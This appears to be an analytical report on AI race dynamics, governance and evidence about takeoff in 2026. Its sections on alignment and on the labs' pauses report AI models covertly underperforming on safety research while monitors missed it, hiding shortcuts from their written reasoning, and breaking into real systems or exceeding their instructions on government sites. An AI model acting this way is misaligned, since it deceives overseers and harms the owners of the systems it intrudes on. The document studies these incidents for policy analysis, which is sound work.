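On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, designs chips. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

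- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and are meant to ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

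The companies also promised to meet regularly to update safety standards. The commitments are voluntary, although the text leaves open making them law later. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish audit results and includes nothing about how fast they develop AI.

Gan's model therefore implies that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before by getting ahead. Audits could still lower risk by making labs put more compute into safety. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from their customers. Turning the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but labs would still choose their own speed.

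This result follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audit findings cannot delay a lab. Real audits might cause delays, because the accord calls on companies to fix the problems that auditors report, and a serious problem could take months to fix. Whether such a problem would delay a release depends on how much power the auditors and the board committee have in practice.

An outside auditor whose findings stay private, and who can't stop a release, could be ignored. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. Months later, the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company had seen a problem, so better monitoring alone might not have prevented the hacking.

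The accord is also a cautious bet in Han and colleagues' terms. If the danger turns out to be small, little will have been lost. But the accord includes no sanctions, so if the danger is large enough that labs need them to behave carefully, its value will depend on whether Congress uses the time to write binding rules. Its signatories already disagree about how much remains to be done. Amodei called it only "a start", while Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished.

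### Rules that suit the industry

Sacks has also accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. Leading companies could gain from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. For example, an audit that costs every company the same is a minor expense for Google but might be a serious one for a startup.

A rule can benefit the companies that wrote it and still lower risk. In most of the race models, having fewer competitors makes the race safer, so a rule that shuts some out could make a catastrophe less likely while raising prices and concentrating power. Regulatory capture does the most damage to safety when the rules burden outsiders but leave the leaders free to race. A limit on how fast the most advanced models can improve mainly restricts the leaders, including Anthropic, whereas paperwork that every company must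 complete favors them.

The accord invites a similar suspicion because it lets the leading companies set safety standards together. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", but self-regulation gives them even more control over the rules than lobbying would. A regulator with its own experts would be harder to capture, which is one reason the state's competence matters.

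### Who checks the government?

Regulators also need oversight. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) asked the Trump administration to publish its framework for frontier AI so that Congress could use it in writing its own rules. The letter argues that if the government reviews frontier models, the public must be able to oversee the government. Secret review could hide favoritism toward some companies, or hide that officials had found a danger and ignored it.

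A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how much pressure a government can apply without owning a lab. Anthropic barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court in March.

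The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. In a democracy, elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do, and it would be strange for a software supplier to overrule them. But few laws yet restrict AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" may permit a great deal. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who can now refuse to take part in a coup, a supplier's refusal might be one of the few obstacles left.

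Competition between labs has a mixed effect on this check. A government can more easily dismiss a supplier's objections when it can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, though it said the agreement included similar limits. The leading labs would be much harder to punish if they all insisted on the same restrictions, but if one gave way, the others would lose contracts and achieve little by refusing.

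Whether a company's veto over government use of its AI makes the world safer depends on how well other checks on the government work. As long as courts and Congress can stop illegal orders, the veto mostly gives unelected executives a say in military policy. It could help prevent a coup if those institutions failed. State ownership would remove the veto, so a government that wanted to run its own AI project safely would have to put other checks in place first.

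## Which of the deciding conditions hold at the end of 2026?

Researchers have tried to measure several of the conditions that decide whether a factor helps or harms. The main ones are how fast AI capabilities are growing, whether the growth comes from compute or software, whether attackers or defenders gain more, how far apart the developers are, and how hard alignment is. The evidence is much better for some than for others. Another condition, whether courts and legislatures can restrain a government, is mostly a matter of judgment.

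### How fast capabilities are growing

Takeoff begins when AI can do research about as well as people can, which has probably not happened yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The current pace of AI development is therefore evidence about the period leading up to takeoff, and only indirect evidence about takeoff itself.

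The best evidence on that pace comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says it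 wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guesses that AI is causing about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

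If METR is right, AI must be multiplying researchers' labor by far more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so AI has to multiply labor by four to nine. Researchers also find the easiest improvements first, so Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies labor by perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

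But the steeper slope may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems step by step through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic's scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each lab has sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds the earlier change, with the best score rising 90 percent faster from April 2024. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

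In 2027, the slope should keep getting steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, but stay roughly where it is if a new training method raised it once. One year of public data isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, although METR's view deserves extra weight because its staff saw the redacted evidence.

A measure that labs could publish regularly would help, but the obvious candidate, pretraining loss, leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released curves of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore miss the gains that nostalgebraist thinks explain the acceleration.

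Benchmarks have limits too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI to the two models with the highest index scores, and neither met the institute's standard for employees. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

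Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was not yet a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Then, in a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. This tells us what the company believes about next year, and adds little to what METR measured. (A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to sound impressive, though it also has legal reasons not to mislead investors.)

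Many forecasters expect slower change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent prediction record) said 2047. In a November debate, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

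The institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's assessment, and some forecasters have clearly been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A late takeoff also wouldn't necessarily be slow. If Shulman and Sandberg are right about software bottlenecks, a takeoff that starts in 2047 could be more abrupt than one that starts in 2028.

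A fast takeoff looks more likely than it did a year ago, but it is far from certain. Even without one, the present pace of progress makes a lead of any given length a bigger advantage. If progress is now twice as fast as in Forethought's estimate, a six-month lead is a tenfold advantage in effective compute instead of about threefold.

### Compute or software

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can miss very capable ones. He says that such a threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic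 has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

This could also be a problem for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centers. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. One commenter points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its strongest may have used more.

Compute remains important. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lab needs chips to train the final model, but also to test ideas and to run the AI systems that help with research.

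Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶-operation run, and no reinforcement learning, so the results may well be different at the frontier. But if data matters as much there, a software-driven takeoff will require AI that can produce better training data as well as better model designs.

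The most important question for takeoff is whether software could keep improving quickly without more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe how, once AI does all the research, better software gives a lab more and better AI researchers, who improve the software again. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so this feedback loop could speed up or die out.

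In the model of Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the outcome depends on r, the returns to software research. Each doubling of software takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Research speed rises with labor to the power p. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, if p is 0.5 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 6 percent less time than the last. If r is 0.8 instead, each takes about 9 percent more.

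Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60 percent chance that progress would at first accelerate. They also assume that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, and that software could become a million to ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before hitting a limit. With compute held fixed, they get these probabilities:

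| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' worth or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years' worth or more | About 20% | About 10% |

Eth and Davidson call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. It leaves out growth in compute, which would speed up progress, and assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Eth and Davidson discuss the bottlenecks of limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, but think that more efficient software could reduce both.

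A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why this can overestimate r. Some algorithms work better in larger training runs, so part of the apparent gain comes from having more chips. In an invented example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. But if the lab had used the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain would have been only 2.5-fold.

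That correction would lower the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. The median estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.9, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion. Davidson expects the real correction to be much smaller, because labs probably measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Labs could settle this by publishing the comparison, as Davidson asks them to do.

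The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute for experiments matters too. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress would take either 7.4 times as much labor or three times as much of both labor and compute. In the second case, the extra labor alone would raise progress only 1.8-fold, which is less than half of the total gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent, and that this makes limits on research compute look more attractive.

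If experiments are the bottleneck, the supply of chips will largely determine the speed of takeoff. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, while compute doubles every six months in Gan's model. At the slower rate, a pause would build up a smaller overhang. If a lab's own supply grew at the industry's rate during a year's pause, the lab would need about a fifth of its compute for capability research to repeat its original takeoff path, instead of an eighth at Gan's rate.

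### Attack and defense

Of AI's abilities, cyberattack is the easiest to test. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its toughest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

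This test measured how well the models could attack, but not the balance between attack and defense. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, perhaps with help from an equally good model. To measure the balance, the institute would have to give defenders the same tools and see how often attackers still got in.

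Evidence on patching is more directly relevant. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. A patch can therefore help attackers until people install it, and a defender who patches hundreds of flaws gives attackers hundreds of patches to study. Firefox has over 200 million users and can update itself, so the delay is probably longer for hospital equipment or factory software.

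Faster patching would also leave many attacks unaffected. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through a software flaw in 20 percent of breaches, and Mandiant's, in which the share was 33 percent. Other attackers used stolen passwords or deceptive emails. So easier bug-finding doesn't translate directly into more or fewer break-ins.

In the short term, cyber capabilities seem to favor attackers wherever fixes spread slowly. That is a reason to give defenders early access before publishing weights, but it doesn't show who will have the advantage once defenders have worked through the backlog of old flaws, and it is weak evidence about biology. According to Zhang, the best models came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on the test OpenAI ran before releasing its open model in 2025. But the test measured only what models know,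 and nobody has a comparable measure of how quickly the world could respond to an engineered disease.

### Gaps between developers

Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeats that range. A more recent figure, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, is four to seven months, but it covers only cyber tasks. The gap can also close completely in particular areas, as it did in December 2025 when an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning benchmarks.

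Since the best open models are Chinese, the lag between American and Chinese developers is probably also some months, at least for released models. The gap in hardware is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The chip shortage would hold Chinese labs back most if American labs stopped advancing, because there would then be less to copy.

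The top American labs are very close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Anthropic's model was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 174, and within about a week OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

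A seven-week gap is nowhere near a decisive lead. Even if capability doubled every month, it would amount to a factor of about three. But with a gap this small, neither lab can be much more cautious on its own without falling behind, and corner-cutting in the race models is greatest under those conditions. However, these scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Both labs keep stronger ones for their own use, so one lab could be more than seven weeks ahead.

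### How hard alignment is

No test measures the difficulty of alignment directly. Labs can report how often a particular model misbehaves, whether monitors catch it, and what happened when the lab tried to correct it, and the 2026 results are not reassuring.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company didn't find the exact cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) described a training run that accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them more than tripled. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the lapses Anthropic disclosed in August included training directly on misaligned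 behavior during a production run and leaving unrestricted AI agents unmonitored while they had access to sensitive resources.

Yet none of this led to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

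These reports are weak evidence about alignment. Some of the failures were avoidable mistakes, which could mean that alignment is easy and labs are careless, or equally that alignment takes more care than a lab can manage during a race. A model may also pose little risk because of what it can't yet do, rather than because its developer aligned it well. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

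The deciding condition is whether the same amount of safety work achieves more or less as models improve, which also depends on future systems. OpenAI's report is weak evidence that it achieves less, since the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no sign of the problem, but one behavior in two models is too little to establish a trend.

A reader of all these reports could still reasonably accept either Hadshar and Davidson's estimate that catastrophe from misaligned AI is less than 10 percent likely or the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for an unrestrained 18-month takeoff. In the invented example of a merger between American labs, the better choice changed at about 22 percent, so the two estimates would lead to different choices.

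### The readings side by side

| Condition | Latest reading | How far it settles the matter | Factors it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeoff | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, or plausibly 1.3 to 3 times | Partly: a fast takeoff is more likely than it seemed a year ago, but the acceleration may not continue | Open weights, one leading project or several, timing of a pause |
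| Compute or software | Algorithms have driven most recent gains; r is probably between 0.4 and 3.6 | Poorly: nobody knows whether software could keep accelerating without more chips | Abundant compute, compute caps, export controls, openness |
| Attack or defense | AI can break into a hardened but undefended network and exploit patches before users install them | Partly for cyberattacks in the short term, hardly at all for biology | Open weights, number of projects |
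| Gaps between developers | Open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks; the top two labs are nearly tied | Fairly well for released models, poorly for internal ones | Number of developers, transparency, slowing down alone, a national project |
| Difficulty of alignment | Labs keep finding misbehavior, some of which their monitors missed; METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low | Hardly at all | One leading project or several, open weights, a slower pace |

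## How can anyone learn how two risk factors interact?

Knowing that takeoff will probably be fast helps someone decide about open weights only if they also know how open weights affect risk at each speed. If the effect depends on speed, the two factors interact. Interactions are usually harder to measure than single effects, even when researchers can run as many trials as they like, and nobody can run trials of an AI takeoff.

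### Why interactions need large samples

Suppose researchers study N people in two equal groups and treat half of each group. To find the average effect, they compare the treated half of the sample with the untreated half. To find the interaction, they subtract the effect in one group from the effect in the other, which compares four quarters of the sample. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction.

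*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) takes its title from these formulas. If an interaction is half as large as the average effect and has twice the standard error, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably takes 16 times as many people. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting such an interaction. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

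But the factor of 16 assumes that the treatment does much the same thing in both groups. The table shows other cases. The last row, a sign flip, applies the same formulas:

| Effect in each group | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 and 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
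| −20 and 60 | 20 | 80 | One quarter |

If the two effects have opposite signs, the difference between them is always more than twice the size of their average, so a sign flip is easier to detect than the average effect.

Reversals that depend on several conditions take much larger samples to detect. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, if researchers can detect an effect with 100 people, showing that a second factor eliminates it takes at least 400, and showing that a third factor eliminates the second factor's influence takes at least 1,600. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors make the race safer only if capabilities are private and matter a lot compared with skipping precautions, so testing that claim would require varying three things at once.

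### Testing for a reversal

Detecting an interaction doesn't establish a sign flip, because a factor with an effect of 10 in one group and 30 in another also shows an interaction. In 1985 Gail and Simon introduced a test specifically for sign flips. It starts from the assumption that the effect has the same direction in every group. With two groups and the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, it rejects this assumption only if one estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other is at least 1.645 standard errors below.

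This is a strict requirement. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the test as biased and not very powerful. "Biased" means that it can miss small reversals even more often than a test that ignored the data and reported a reversal at random 5 percent of the time. If both effects are close to zero, the test detects a reversal only when both estimates are far off by chance, which happens about once in 200 trials.

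A failure to find an interaction can also mislead. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends relying on a trial's overall result if the test for interaction is not significant. That is sensible when effects rarely reverse between subgroups. But if there is good reason to expect a reversal and the trial is small, the overall result may be wrong for every subgroup.

In the invented example of open release, publishing the weights lowered risk by four percentage points in a slow takeoff and raised it by six in a fast one. Suppose someone could rerun history many times, with a slow takeoff in half the runs and a fast one in the other half, and decide at random in each run whether to publish the weights. They would need about 2,300 runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the interaction. For the same chance, they would need about 5,200 runs to show with Gail and Simon's test that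 the effect changes direction, and about 60,000 to detect the average effect, a one-point increase in risk.

We will get one takeoff at most. If labs release their weights and takeoff is fast, a catastrophe may leave nobody to study the result. If we survive, that should hardly change anyone's mind about whether release raised the risk of catastrophe. The chance of survival is 64 percent if release raised the risk from 30 to 36 percent, and 70 percent if release had no effect.

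Researchers therefore have to study parts of the mechanism that they can observe more than once, such as how people behave when a rival gets ahead.

### A race with 338 players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such a study in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 338 people online and paired them, each playing a company in a technology race. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units while Safe earned 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 while Safe earned 0.6.

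The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

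Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60 percent as with 90. Their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their choices either. (The 10 percent version was a later addition.)

The rival's previous choice best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. For a player who was tied with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that position in the race also mattered is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when the analysis ignored first-round choices (p = 0.113).

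In these data, the effect of a lead may even change direction. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step of lead raised the odds of another Unsafe choice by nearly a fifth instead of lowering them. The significant interaction (p = 0.011) shows that the effect of a lead differs between the two situations, but the positive effect itself is small and could easily be zero.

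These findings about rivals and position came from exploring the data after the planned tests failed, so they need confirmation in a new experiment. They also may not be causal, because both players' choices in a round depend on everything that happened before it.

Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every player had one rival and the same reasons to beat them. They would have had to vary both competition and risk to learn how the two interact.

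### What online players can show about labs

The players in this experiment risked small sums of their own. They couldn't harm anyone else, had no colleagues or regulators, and finished in a few rounds. A lab's decision about safety involves many people, some of whom object, and a mistake might kill people who had no say in it.

The players also earned much less than they could have. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7 units, while two who always chose Safe could each expect 59. Players in that version still chose Unsafe often. Perhaps competition does lead people to act against their better judgment, or perhaps the players didn't work out the odds in a short online game. A company with billions at stake would presumably do the calculation, though it might still race.

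An experiment like this can test whether people respond to incentives in the way a model assumes, including when risk factors interact, but it can't tell us how likely a lab is to skip precautions. For example, Armstrong and colleagues' model implies that revealing capabilities makes a two-team race safer if skipping precautions matters a lot compared with capability, and more dangerous if it matters little. An experimenter could randomly assign pairs to the four combinations of these two factors. If people behaved exactly as the model predicts at µ = 0.5 and µ = 4, about 2,000 players would give an 80 percent chance of passing Gail and Simon's test. That is six times as many as Domingos and Han recruited, but not impossible. The experiment would need fewer players if it measured how much safety each player chose, not just whether a disaster occurred.

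### Did rivals respond to OpenAI's pauses?

Real labs sometimes provide a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing much as an experimenter would. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 look like promising cases, because in Gan's model one lab's restraint can make its rivals either slow down or speed up.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that. The company said it paused because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

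One rival, Anthropic, did slow down, suspending its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). But it had its own reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported on July 30, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, and another incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4.

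Both labs were also under other pressures to pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 employees of leading labs had signed an open letter on pacing AI development, and that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in mid-August to a motor race under a caution flag, except that nobody had formally agreed to slow down. With so many possible causes in a few weeks, we can't tell how much of Anthropic's pause, if any, was a response to OpenAI's.

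The timing of the disclosures makes this harder still. OpenAI published its account on August 18, after the two weeks were over, and Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31. Labs can't respond to restraint they don't know about. The same problem arises in Fudenberg and Koh's model when rivals see each other's progress late.

OpenAI's second pause came in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause followed the disclosure of summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and gives a different trigger, a research model that had gained limited internet access. Someone studying how rivals reacted would need to know which date to start from.

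No study seems to have compared the labs' pace before, during and after either pause, and public data probably couldn't support one. Two weeks of progress amounts to only about half a point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Labs also release models on their own schedules, often months after training them. Even a convincing finding that rivals didn't react would settle little, because in Gan's baseline model, rivals don't react to a small amount of restraint.

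The pauses are better evidence on whether labs use the time. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures mostly help a lab contain its current models, and provide little evidence about whether a longer pause would produce better alignment research.

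More pauses may follow, since Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants pacing to be predictable and verifiable instead of ad hoc. That would also make pauses easier to learn from, because a pause scheduled in advance wouldn't coincide with the latest scandal. But to study an interaction, researchers would need pauses under different conditions, such as some by a lab with a long lead and some by a lab nearly tied with its rivals.

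### What open releases did

There also seems to be no study of how a major open-weight release affected both misuse and defense. The obvious method, counting attacks and fixes before and after a release, is hard to use because leading developers publish new models so often that the periods being compared usually include other releases. Closed models also improve during those periods, and attackers don't report which model they used.

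An open-weight model is released to the whole world at once, so no country can serve as a comparison group. But patching speed varies, because some software updates itself within days and some goes unpatched for months until a technician updates it. If open weights help attackers mainly where fixes spread slowly, attacks on slow-patching software should rise more after a big release than attacks on fast-patching software. Researchers could check this across several releases without knowing which model was behind each attack. They would have to account for other differences between the two kinds of software, since hospitals may attract more criminals than browser makers do. The results also wouldn't apply to biology.

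History is even less help with longer pauses, given how few clear examples AI Impacts found in several hundred graphs of other technologies.

### Asking forecasters

If we can't observe the outcomes, we can ask well-informed people what they expect and find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for what it called an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

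The two groups hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of that change was unrelated to the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public began giving AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

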